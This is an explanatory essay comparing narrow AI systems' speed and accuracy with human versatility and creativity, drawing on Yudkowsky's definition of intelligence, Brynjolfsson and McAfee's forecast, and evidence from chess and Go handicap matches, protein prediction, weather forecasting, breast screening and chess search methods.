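# Narrow AI's speed and accuracy compared with the versatility and creativity of human minds

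## What is being compared, and what did the arguments of 2013 and 2014 say?

Narrow artificial intelligence is AI built or trained for one task or a few related tasks, such as playing chess or estimating whether a borrower will default. It may be much faster and more accurate than any human at that task, but it is usually of no use for anything else. A person who loses to a chess program can still cook dinner, argue and learn a new language. Writers on AI have long used this contrast both to explain what intelligence is and to guess which kinds of work people will continue to do.

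In the early 2010s, when nearly every AI system in use did one job, two texts set out influential versions of the contrast. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, used it to define intelligence in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT used it in their book *The Second Machine Age* (2014) to forecast which human skills would keep their value as computers improved.

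### Narrow systems and general-purpose models

The standard example of a narrow system is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Another IBM machine, Watson, beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. A general-purpose model is a single trained model that people use for many unrelated tasks. It is usually a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on vast quantities of it. The same model may summarise a contract and write computer code.

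The two are also built differently. A chess program's designers know from the start what it is for. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers of a general-purpose model first "pre-train" it on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months and gives it a broad base of information. They then refine it with further examples or by rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones. The builders of the base model need not know what anyone will later adapt it to do, as *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out.

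The line between narrow and general-purpose AI is blurred. The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but it does not specify how wide. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose, though many people would call it narrow. The report's reason is that chemists can adapt such models to related tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact.

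*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) argues that if a language model is narrow because it "only does language", then the notion of a single domain no longer means anything. It proposes judging narrowness by how much of the adapting humans do, so a system that needs a hundred human interventions for each deployment is narrower than one that needs ten. By that measure, most of today's large models are narrow. The measure captures machines' real dependence on human engineers, but it calls both a chess engine and a chatbot narrow. A comparison with human versatility has to keep the difference between those two in view, so the everyday sense of "narrow", which is based on the range of tasks a system can do, works better here.

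A domain is a set of tasks that share rules, inputs and a standard of success, such as chess or mortgage underwriting. Transfer means using what one has learned on one task to do or learn another. It is near when the tasks are similar, as when a chess player picks up a variant with a larger board, and far when they are dissimilar, as when the same player tries to apply chess planning to running a business. Ideation, a term Brynjolfsson and McAfee rely on heavily, means coming up with good new ideas or concepts, including new questions.

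### Four meanings of "better"

A claim that machines are better than people, or the reverse, may be about speed, accuracy, breadth or originality. Speed is how quickly a task gets done. Accuracy is how often the answer is right or, in a game, how often the player wins. Breadth is how many domains a mind or machine can handle and how much those domains differ. Originality is producing ideas that are both new and good.

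Speed and accuracy were separate advantages in Watson's *Jeopardy!* match, because the game rewards pressing the buzzer quickly as well as knowing the answer. Brynjolfsson and McAfee discussed the match in *Winning the Race With Ever-Smarter Machines*, in MIT Sloan Management Review. A reader, Doug Laney, commented below the article that Watson had a direct wire to the signal that opened the buzzers, while humans took an estimated 300 to 400 milliseconds to respond. Watson also received its clues as text, while the contestants had to read or hear them. If Laney is right, some of the winning margin came from speed, and the final score does not show how much came from speed and how much from accuracy.

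People who measure AI systems now tend to separate depth, meaning how well a system performs, from breadth. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme by Morris and colleagues that grades performance finely but allows only two degrees of breadth, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to having only two degrees and proposed five, the highest of which covers every cognitive task that humans do. A graded scale seems right, because a program that plays both chess and draughts is broader than Deep Blue but still far narrower than a teenager's mind.

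Breadth can also mean either what a system can already do or what it can learn to do. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort current definitions of "artificial general intelligence" partly by this distinction. Some definitions require a machine that can perform many tasks without further learning, while others require one that learns new tasks quickly. Human breadth is mostly learned, since nobody is born able to play chess or rebuild a gearbox. A machine that had all of an adult's skills at release but could not learn new ones would match the adult in the first sense and fall well short in the second.

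*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that a mind is generally intelligent if it can reach many kinds of goal in many kinds of setting, and that any attempt to reduce this ability to a single quantity is arbitrary. A capable system may therefore fail at something that looks obvious and still have a claim to general intelligence. Likewise, an excellent score on one kind of test, such as an IQ test, doesn't justify assuming ability beyond what it tests.

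### Yudkowsky's definition

Yudkowsky's paper examines the "intelligence explosion", an idea that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. The idea is that a machine good enough at designing machines could design a better one, which could design a better one still. To examine it, Yudkowsky uses a working notion of intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which he builds in three steps.

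Yudkowsky begins with optimization power, the ability to steer the future towards preferred outcomes. Deep Blue could steer a chessboard towards positions that it labelled as wins, even with Kasparov trying to steer it elsewhere. The more demanding the preference, the smaller the target. Suppose that random moves would beat a given opponent once in a million games. A player who wins nearly every time is then hitting a target that fills a millionth of the space. Yudkowsky adds that one can often predict where such a process will end without predicting how it will get there. Deep Blue's programmers could expect it to win, but they could not predict its every move, because anyone who could would be at least as good at chess as the machine.

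If intelligence were only optimization power, Deep Blue would be as good an example of it as Kasparov, so the argument also considers breadth. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Similarly, Deep Blue only played chess, while people operate in many domains and learn new ones.

A definition based on breadth alone would also count natural selection as intelligent. Evolution has no mind, but it optimizes for reproduction across very different domains, through wings, poisons, eyes and instincts. Yudkowsky distinguishes human engineers from evolution by their efficiency, since they find good designs faster and with less computation. He suspects that they do this by reasoning about whole classes of designs, while evolution has to try out individual organisms, but he presents this as a hypothesis about people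 and keeps it out of the definition. *Playing Taboo with Intelligence* illustrates the efficiency condition with money. If Bill Gates gives a man ten billion dollars, the man can achieve far more goals in far more settings, but he has not become more intelligent. Measuring intelligence therefore requires dividing what an agent achieves by the resources it used.

Yudkowsky is more tentative about this definition than some people who borrow it. He offers it as part of "my own personal theory" and compares himself to an early scientist asking why fire is hot. If that scientist defined fire as the release of phlogiston (a substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off), the definition would assume an answer that might be false. It would be safer to define fire by pointing at the bright hot stuff coming out of the sticks. Yudkowsky also says that his definition, which he devised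 for other work, might not suit the study of an intelligence explosion.

He also does not treat human ability as a ceiling. He sees "great visible headroom" above it, and finds it remarkable that people can program computers at all with brains that evolved to make bows and arrows. He disputes the idea, which he takes from a Greg Egan novel, that a mind at the human level can already think anything thinkable. The usual argument for this idea is that a universal Turing machine can simulate any other computer, and a person with enough paper can simulate a Turing machine. He replies that someone unable to grasp linear algebra could, given endless time and paper tape, simulate the brain of the mathematician John von Neumann by hand and still not understand linear algebra. He therefore prefers to say that humans have "significantly more generally applicable intelligence" than chimpanzees, rather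 than general intelligence.

The same dispute returned a dozen years later. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, deny that human intelligence is general in any meaningful way. They argue that evolution specialised people for survival in the physical world, and that people feel their intelligence is general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. In their view, even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, is good only compared with other humans, who are bad at chess. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk answered that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain can learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. The reply was that real brains have little time, memory or data and handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

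Goldfeder and colleagues have the stronger argument about Turing machines, for much the same reason Yudkowsky gave in 2013. But the Carlsen example is about accuracy, not breadth. Carlsen can drive, raise money and learn a language, which the program that beats him cannot do. The contrast between engineer and beaver requires only that humans have a much broader range of abilities than whatever they are compared with, and nobody in this dispute denies that they have a much broader range than Deep Blue.

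The human side of the comparison is also ambiguous. Human versatility can mean that an ordinary educated adult can do many things, or that humanity can do almost anything it cares about because different people go into medicine, plumbing and mathematics. Yudkowsky concedes that some of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from billions of people pooling what they know through speech and writing, and that one should not credit that part to the individual brain. Comparisons with a machine easily shift from the individual to the species, which is much harder for a machine to match.

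### Brynjolfsson and McAfee's forecast

The forecast in *The Second Machine Age* grew out of an earlier one by Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, economists at MIT and Harvard. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), they asked which tasks people do better than computers and which computers do better than people. *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands* (2005), a paper adapted from the book, lays out the underlying theory. They reasoned that all human work involves processing information and that computers process information by executing rules. A computer can therefore take over a task if someone can put the information into a form it can use and express the processing as rules.

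Some rules are deductive. An airport kiosk checks a credit card number against the reservation database and prints a boarding pass, and if anything unforeseen happens, the passenger goes to a desk agent. Other rules are inductive, meaning that statisticians estimate them from past cases. At the American mortgage company Fannie Mae, statisticians used earlier loans to work out how well fourteen items on an application predicted default within four years, and software then applied the resulting equation to new applicants.

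A third group of tasks seemed out of reach for computers. A truck driver turning left against oncoming traffic takes in the street, the pavement, the brake pedal and the steering wheel all at once, and could not state the rules he uses to decide when to go. Levy and Murnane quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi: "We can know more than we can tell." They put writing a convincing legal brief in the same group. They also noted that software mostly solves problems its programmers foresaw. If a new car's power seat fails because components interact in a way no engineer anticipated, the diagnostic computer finds nothing wrong and the mechanic has to work out the cause without it.

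Levy and Murnane therefore argued that two kinds of work would gain in value. One was "expert thinking", which solves problems that have no routine solution, and the other was "complex communication", which conveys a particular interpretation of information and not just the information. They expected the boundary between people and computers to shift, but always in a way that made both kinds of work more important.

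In 2004 the economists Levy and Murnane, writing about a driver's left turn, found it "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that would replicate the driver's behaviour. At first, events supported their view. In that year's Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles run by the American defence research agency DARPA, the best entry covered less than eight miles of a 142-mile desert route. But in October 2010 Google announced that its self-driving cars were already travelling on public roads, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in MIT Sloan Management Review, compared that announcement with the 2004 passage. Engineers did not have to replicate the driver's behaviour, because laser sensors and detailed maps let them get a car round the corner by other means.

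*The Second Machine Age* notes, as a warning, that machines had already moved into the areas Levy and Murnane reserved for people, which Brynjolfsson and McAfee call pattern recognition and complex communication. (Levy and Murnane themselves used "pattern recognition" for the inductive tasks that computers could do, and "pure pattern recognition" for the ones they could not.) In chapter 12, Brynjolfsson and McAfee nevertheless propose a new boundary, based on the frame, which is the range of inputs and situations for which a system was prepared. Machines are excellent inside the frame but poor outside it. Watson, the *Jeopardy!* champion, would lose to a child at any other television game show unless its makers substantially reprogrammed it.

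According to the chapter, people keep an edge in ideation, large-frame pattern recognition and the most complex forms of communication. Large-frame recognition means noticing what matters when the relevant signs could come from anywhere and through any of the senses, as when a manager at the clothing chain Zara judges what customers will want next. This list seems to concede some of the human advantages claimed in the 2004 list, since it narrows pattern recognition to the large-frame kind and communication to its most complex forms. Ideation is the new entry, and the case for a human edge now depends mostly on it.

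To support this claim, the authors say that nobody had yet seen a truly creative machine. Software had produced rhyming lines but never a true poem, and programs could write clean prose but couldn't work out what to write about next. Attempts to create software that writes good software had failed. The authors define ideation as producing *good* new ideas, because a computer can easily shuffle words into new combinations.

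Some of these statements are easier to check than others. Whether a program can write good software is a question of fact that any competent engineer can settle by running the code. Whether a program is "truly creative" depends on who is judging. The claim about a true poem is even harder to check, because the authors take their standard from Wordsworth, who described poetry as an overflow of powerful feeling recollected in tranquillity, and no reader can verify from the page that the writer felt anything.

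Brynjolfsson and McAfee did not hold this position for long. Three years after their chapter made ideation the leading human advantage, MIT IDE's *What if Machines are Better than Humans at Creativity?* (2017) introduced an excerpt from their next book, *Machine, Platform, Crowd*, with the remark that industrial design shows machines "getting quite good" at producing powerful new ideas on their own.

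### A definition and a forecast

The two arguments start from the same observation but are open to different objections. Yudkowsky defines a quantity, and no invention can refute a definition. A machine that moved freely between domains would score higher than Deep Blue did, and his remarks about headroom suggest that he would expect it to go on to overtake people. One can still object that the definition is unhelpful, or that breadth is too vague to measure. Brynjolfsson and McAfee make a claim about the labour market for some years ahead and give examples, so a single program that writes good software counts against it.

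The two accounts also explain new ideas differently. Yudkowsky's definition has three parts, and originality is not one of them. He attributes the honeycomb dam, an original idea, to breadth, because the engineer has seen both the hive and the dam and can combine them. If new ideas generally arise this way, a machine with enough breadth should start having them without any separate creative ability. Brynjolfsson and McAfee treat ideation as a separate skill, which includes deciding which question is worth asking. Choosing the question fits Yudkowsky's 2013 definition poorly, because an optimizer needs a ranking of outcomes before it can begin, and a person who thinks of something nobody asked for has often changed the ranking.

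## How far ahead of people are narrow systems in their own domains?

Yudkowsky, Brynjolfsson and McAfee all assumed that a machine can be far ahead of people in a single domain. The size of the lead depends on the domain and on what the machine is compared with. Chess and Go programs are compared with human players, protein structure predictions with laboratory experiments, and weather forecasting programs with other programs. In breast screening, the largest trial compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who did not.

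### Chess ratings

Chess players measure strength with the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised. A player's rating rises after better results than expected and falls after worse ones. The difference between two ratings predicts the average score between the players, with a win counting as one point and a draw as half a point:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opponent − R_self) / 400))

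When two players have equal ratings, the exponent in the Elo formula is zero and each player's expected score is one half. For a player with an 800-point advantage, the exponent is −800/400, or −2, so the expected score is 1/(1 + 10⁻²), or about 0.99. The weaker player can expect about one win or two draws in a hundred games.

In December 2026 the highest-rated human is Magnus Carlsen at 2804, his lowest rating since November 2010, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). Chess programs are rated on separate lists. CCRL (2026), a group of volunteer testers, ranked Stockfish 17.1 first at 3792 on 16 May, based on almost two million fast games between programs. Stockfish has improved since then, and its team puts the gain from version 18 to version 19 alone at up to 44 points.

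Stockfish's rating of 3792 is 988 points above Carlsen's 2804, and the Elo formula predicts that Carlsen would score about one point in 296 games. That prediction is unreliable because the two ratings come from separate pools of players. The formula uses only rating differences, so the testers could add 500 points to every engine's rating without changing any prediction about games between engines. The 3792 measures Stockfish's strength relative to other engines, and nothing in the list ties it to the human scale.

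Even among engines, one program can have very different ratings. In *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, Banks (2026) published lists for several chess variants with shuffled starting positions, and Stockfish 18 was rated 4093 in one and 3829 in another. Some of the difference may come from the variants themselves, but neither number is a definitive measure of the program's strength. Banks advises readers to look at many lists.

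A safer conclusion is that superhuman chess programs are now common. Goldfeder and colleagues remark that writing a program that plays much better than Carlsen is no longer particularly difficult. In the longer of Banks's lists, the 55th-ranked engine is 433 points behind the leader. If the human and engine rating scales are even roughly comparable, that engine would also beat every living human.

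### Chess with a piece missing

Games between a person and an engine avoid the problem of separate rating pools. The engine wins nearly all level games, so these give little information about the size of the gap, and organisers give the person a head start instead. In odds chess, the engine starts without one of its pieces, and the handicap that makes the contest even measures the gap. In games between strong players, a player who loses a knight for nothing normally resigns.

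Most of the recent evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built around a neural network. In March 2024 it played without a knight against the grandmaster David Navara, who won six games, lost two and drew two. The engine's developers then trained a network specifically for games in which it starts a piece down. In December the grandmaster Awonder Liang, rated almost the same as Navara, won one game against the new version, lost six and drew seven, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025).

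Stronger players than Liang have also lost, at least in blitz, where each side typically has three minutes plus two seconds a move. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the odds programs on home computers, reported in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) that Caruana scored half a point in nine games at knight odds. Nakamura then lost a knight-odds match by 14 points to 2. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), Kaufman described a further match in which the engine gave up a rook instead. Nakamura expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference, and had the first move in eight of the fourteen games, but lost by 9.5 to 4.5. He drew a match, played at an even faster speed, only when the engine gave up its queen.

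In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could come out ahead over 30 blitz games in which the engine started without its queen and the human without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters tried and failed. Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, won the prize, finishing ahead 20 to 14 after losing the first day. The engine usually spent one to two seconds per move.

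The programs in these matches are specialized even among chess engines. An ordinary engine assumes that its opponent will find the best reply. Kaufman explains that, from a lost position, it therefore tends to pick the move that would hold out longest against a perfect player, even when a riskier move would give a human more chances to go wrong. For the same reason, more calculation eventually makes an odds program worse. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that, with the usual search method, this happens beyond about 800 positions a move when the engine lacks its queen, 10,000 when it lacks a rook and 20,000 when it lacks a knight. The paper's alternative search eases that limit and gained another 150 rating points against people online. The handicaps therefore measure how much human mistakes help an opponent tuned to provoke them, and they would not carry over to a game against another engine.

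People do much better when they have time to think. In January 2025 Joel Benjamin, a former US champion who had advised IBM's Deep Blue team in 1997, played Leela, which started each game without a knight. He had an hour for each game plus 30 seconds a move, while the engine still played almost instantly. Benjamin's rating was 2473, far below Nakamura's, yet he led 4–3 with one game left.

A larger test followed that November in Jerusalem, where 17 players faced the engine at rook odds with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. None was a grandmaster, and their average rating was 2166. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) gives the engine's record as 18 wins, 8 draws and 5 losses, while it played up to a dozen games at once on one home computer. In each game the engine lost, its opponent's move accuracy was at least 97%, as measured by Stockfish. Many of the players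 were young and probably stronger than their ratings, so the result may understate the engine's performance.

The same report compares these slow games with blitz games at rook odds against grandmasters in the world's top 50, whose average rating was 2714. The engine won 39 of the blitz games, drew 11 and lost 9, scoring 75%. Under the Elo formula, that score implies an advantage of about 195 points, so the engine performed like a player rated 2909. In the slow games at Jerusalem, its performance rating was only 2321. Leela's developers estimate that in classical games, which last for hours, the engine would be evenly matched when giving rook odds to a player rated about 2400 or knight odds to one rated about 2600. If they are right, Carlsen would probably beat the engine at knight odds in a slow game, though nobody has tested this.

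### Go

Programs surpassed the best human players later in Go than in chess. Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play* that computer Go had been stuck at strong amateur level for years, and that specialists expected grandmaster strength to take at least another decade. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the leading professional Lee Sedol 4–1, and the following year it beat the champion Ke Jie. DeepMind's next version, AlphaGo Zero, won all 100 games against the program that had beaten Lee.

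Since then the interesting matches have been handicap matches. In handicap Go, the weaker player takes Black and places extra stones before White's first move. In 2026 Shin Jinseo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, played KataGo, a leading open-source program, with a two-stone handicap. Shin also had a time advantage, and the organisers chose the conditions to give both sides a roughly equal chance, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026). Shin won 2–1. He won the last game by 11.5 points, with five hours to KataGo's 20 seconds a move, according to *World Go Champion Shin Jin-seo Defeats AI KataGo in Handicap Match*.

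Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely, but the human side did better than some had expected. Before a test event that April between professionals and AI, xela guessed in *Code Name*, a Go forum thread, that a professional would need three or four stones, judging from games played in 2024. Shin is stronger than most professionals and had far more time than the machine, so two stones with a large time advantage is a fair estimate of what the best human needs. Other professionals would presumably need more. The estimate applies only to normal play, since people have also beaten strong Go programs without a handicap by using odd strategies that the programs handle badly.

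### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists usually find the shape by firing X-rays at crystals of the protein or by imaging frozen samples with an electron microscope. This often takes months and sometimes years. Predicting the shape from the sequence of amino acids would save much of that work.

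Since 1994 a contest called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has tested predictions of protein structure every two years. The organisers give entrants the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out but not published, or will soon work out. Independent assessors then compare each prediction with the laboratory's structure. Because entrants have not seen the answers, they cannot adjust their methods to fit them.

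The contest's main accuracy score, the global distance test, runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted chain over the real one and calculate the percentage of its amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, less than the width of a typical atom. The score is the average of the four percentages. If 70% of a chain is within 1 ångström, 90% within 2, 98% within 4 and all of it within 8, the score is 89.5.

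In the 2020 CASP contest for predicting protein structures, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4. John Moult, one of the contest's founders, had informally described a score of around 90 as comparable to laboratory methods. Jumper, Evans, Pritzel and colleagues (2021), in *Highly Accurate Protein Structure Prediction with AlphaFold*, reported a typical error of 0.96 ångströms for the protein's backbone, against 2.8 for the next best entry. Their network could process a chain of 384 amino acids in about a minute on one graphics processor, not counting the preliminary search for related sequences. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, called the folding of single protein units nearly solved by the 2024 contest.

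AlphaFold beat other prediction methods at CASP, but laboratory methods are still more accurate. Terwilliger and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold Predictions Are Valuable Hypotheses and Accelerate but Do Not Replace Experimental Structure Determination*, found that predictions typically differed from published structures by 1.0 ångström, while two laboratory structures of the same protein in different crystals typically differed by only 0.6. The predictions are close enough for many purposes, and no laboratory can match their volume. In 2022 DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute expanded their public database to more than 200 million predicted structures, when the world's archive of experimental structures held fewer than 200,000.

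### Weather forecasts

In weather forecasting, the comparison is between two kinds of program, because no forecaster could calculate next week's weather for the whole planet by hand. The older kind divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves the equations of physics for each cell, step by step, on a supercomputer. The newer kind is a neural network that has learned from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next.

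*Learning Skillful Medium-Range Global Weather Forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez, Willson and colleagues, 2023) compared DeepMind's learned model GraphCast with the main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. GraphCast had the smaller error on 90% of the 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and number of days ahead that were tested. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single specialised chip. DeepMind says the conventional method can take hours on a supercomputer with hundreds of machines.

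A low average error can make a learned model look better than it is. When a storm might pass either north or south of a city, a blurred forecast halfway between the two often has a lower average error than a sharp forecast that puts the storm on the wrong side. Forecasters address this by running an ensemble, a set of forecasts that together show the range of possible outcomes. GenCast, a later DeepMind model, produces ensembles. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez, Alet and colleagues (2024) found in *Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Machine Learning* that it was more skilful than the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 targets. Each 15-day forecast in the ensemble took about eight minutes on one chip.

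The European Centre put a learned model into regular service in February 2025, reporting gains of up to 20% on some measures and about a thousandth of the energy use per forecast. It also kept running its physics-based system, which helps to produce the estimate of the current atmosphere that the learned model starts each forecast from. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Models Outperform AI Weather Forecasts of Record-Breaking Extremes*, found that the Centre's physics-based model made smaller errors than leading learned models on record heat, cold and wind.

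### Breast screening

In much of Europe, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. MASAI, a randomised trial within Sweden's national screening programme, tested whether AI could replace some of that reading. It assigned 105,934 women in equal proportions to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that, in the AI group, a commercial program scored each woman's mammograms for cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists. Its makers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 scans, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*.

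Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a trial in which screening with AI found 29% more cancers and cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, because some tumours grow too slowly to ever cause harm. A harder test is the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. This was the main question in the trial's final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026).

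HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports an interval cancer rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The trial gives good evidence that the AI-supported method does not miss substantially more cancers, but it does not establish that the method misses fewer, as headlines about a 12% cut implied. It was a non-inferiority trial, designed to test whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than an agreed margin. With about 53,000 women in each group, the two rates amount to roughly 82 missed cancers against 93, a difference that chance could easily produce.

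The evidence for a gain is stronger on sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening catches. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates, a reference service for doctors. Most of the rise in sensitivity comes from the extra cancers found at screening, so it may overstate the benefit if some of those were harmless. AusDoc reports that the AI group also had 27% fewer interval cancers (those that screening missed) of the more aggressive subtypes, which is somewhat reassuring.

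The MASAI trial shows that one radiologist using the program, or two for the riskiest mammograms, can do at least as well as two radiologists without it. A radiologist read every mammogram in both groups and the program never worked alone, so the trial does not show that the program outperforms radiologists.

### Speed, accuracy and scale

The lead in accuracy over people is clearest in the two board games, although speed accounts for part of it. Leela's performance at rook odds was nearly 600 points lower in slow games than in blitz, because the humans could use the extra time to avoid mistakes. But when the Stockfish team announced Stockfish 11, an older version, it estimated that the engine could match the human champion on an ordinary four-core processor with a thousandth of the champion's time. Nobody has played that match, but Leela's one-second moves against players with an hour or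 more suggest the estimate is plausible.

AlphaFold's advantages over the laboratory are speed and scale. It is slightly less accurate than a good experiment, but it can give a biologist a usable structure for a protein that no laboratory would have had time to study. Learned weather models are faster and, on average, more accurate than other forecasting programs, and they need so little computing power that forecasters can run larger ensembles. The best-supported gain in the Swedish trial was also in scale, since the same number of radiologists could screen many more women.

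Chess and Go, then, are the only domains where the machine is plainly more accurate than the best human working alone. They are also the domains where the rules determine the winner, so a program can play millions of games and learn from every result without waiting for laboratory results or a two-year follow-up.

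## Why are narrow systems so fast and accurate?

Electronic circuits switch far faster than nerve cells, which explains part of the machines' lead. But a fast processor still plays chess badly if its program is poor. Much of the progress since Deep Blue has come from better ways of searching through possible moves and from programs that learn by playing against themselves. These methods suit some tasks far better than others, which helps explain why the machines' lead is clearer in Go than in breast screening.

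### Faster hardware

Yudkowsky compares the speed of the brain's components with what physics allows. Neurons fire about 2 to 200 times a second, and their signals travel at 1 to 100 metres a second, less than a millionth of the speed of light. He concludes that thought could run at least a million times faster without quantum computers or other exotic hardware. A mind sped up that much would live a year in 31 seconds. He argues only that such a mind is physically possible, and none existed when he made the argument.

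The brain makes up for its slow parts by using very many of them at once. A neuron fires only about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in a second can involve billions of neurons but only about a hundred steps in sequence. Neuroscientists call this the "hundred-step rule". Yudkowsky estimates that a 2013 processor could run about a hundred trillion steps in sequence in a day. The processor's advantage is therefore greatest when each step depends on the one before, as in long division or working through a chess variation move by move, and smaller when billions of neurons can share the work, as in recognising a face.

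Extra speed stops helping when a thinker has to wait for the outside world. Yudkowsky's examples are astronomy and high-energy physics, where researchers use every available minute of telescope or accelerator time. Astronomers who thought twice as fast would only be "twice as frustrated about telescope time". Mathematics is at the other extreme, because mathematicians wait for little except their own thinking.

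Yudkowsky suspects that thinking speed limits most fields more than equipment does. His evidence is that most laboratories close at night so researchers can sleep. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because experiments can continue in an empty building. Cells grow overnight, and the Swedish breast-screening trial needed its two-year follow-up however quickly anyone read the scans. He also expects people would invest in faster instruments if instruments became the bottleneck, but accepts that building an instrument takes much longer than rewriting a program.

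### Searching a game tree

Chess programs look ahead by exploring a game tree. The current position is the root, each legal move is a branch leading to a new position, and each reply branches again. A program that could follow every branch to the end of the game would play perfectly, but chess has far too many branches for that. Programs therefore stop at some depth, measured in plies (single moves by one player), and apply an evaluation function, which gives each position a score, usually in units of pawns. They then work backwards using a rule called minimax, in which the program takes the highest score available on its own turn and assumes the lowest on the opponent's.

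Suppose a program is choosing between two moves. If it plays the first, the opponent's best reply leaves the program a pawn ahead, so that move is worth +1. If it plays the second, one of the opponent's replies wins the program's queen, a loss of about nine pawns. The second move can't be worth more than −9, so the program can reject it without examining any other reply. This shortcut, alpha-beta pruning, never changes the final choice. It saves the most work when the program examines good moves first.

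A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so without pruning, looking four plies (two moves by each side) further ahead would multiply the number of positions by about 1.5 million. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999), by the designer of those chips, puts the usual increase at up to a thousandfold. That is far smaller, but the growth is still exponential, so each thousandfold increase in a computer's speed would let it look only about four plies further ahead.

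According to Yudkowsky, each extra ply seems to add a roughly constant number of rating points, so exponential growth in computing produces steady growth in strength. A graph from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, fits this pattern. It shows the ratings of chess programs rising in almost a straight line for more than 30 years while computing capacity grew exponentially.

A newer measurement suggests that the returns from extra search can be even worse. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) tested a home-made engine at 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 searches a move, where each search follows one path down the tree. The three tenfold increases added 469, 189 and 137 rating points. Some of this decline may come from the test itself, because the two deepest settings ran several searches at once, which tends to make each one less useful.

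Better programming can improve a chess program more than a faster machine can. If a program stops searching just after its queen has taken a pawn, it may miss that the opponent can take the queen. Most chess programs therefore keep following captures beyond their normal depth until the position is quiet. Hsu cites an early test in which a program that followed captures this way matched one that searched four plies deeper without doing so. Following the captures multiplied the number of positions to search by two to four, while searching four extra plies would have multiplied it by up to a thousand.

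A program with a better evaluation function also doesn't need to search as deeply. In version 12, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network trained to predict the score their old formula would give after a search of moderate depth. *Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2021) reports that the network was about half as fast as the formula but accurate enough to more than make up for the lost speed.

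Programs also save time by looking less deeply at moves that seem bad, so they are sometimes slow to find a good move that looks bad, or miss it. Maharaj and colleagues tested two engines on a corrected version of Plaskett's Puzzle, an endgame problem whose solution includes an unlikely-looking sacrifice. When the grandmaster James Plaskett showed the puzzle to top players at a tournament in 1987, only Mikhail Tal solved it. Stockfish 14 took 24 minutes on an ordinary processor. Leela Chess Zero had not found the solution after examining 60 million positions, more than 90% of which followed the same wrong first move.

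### Deep Blue and Rybka

Yudkowsky compares two chess systems to show how much programs had improved. He gives Deep Blue a rating of around 2,700 and a speed of 11.8 billion floating-point operations (calculations on numbers with decimal places) a second. Rybka 3, a later program running on a desktop processor, was rated 3,202 and, by his figures, used 2.4 billion operations a second, so it was about 500 points stronger with about a fifth as many operations a second.

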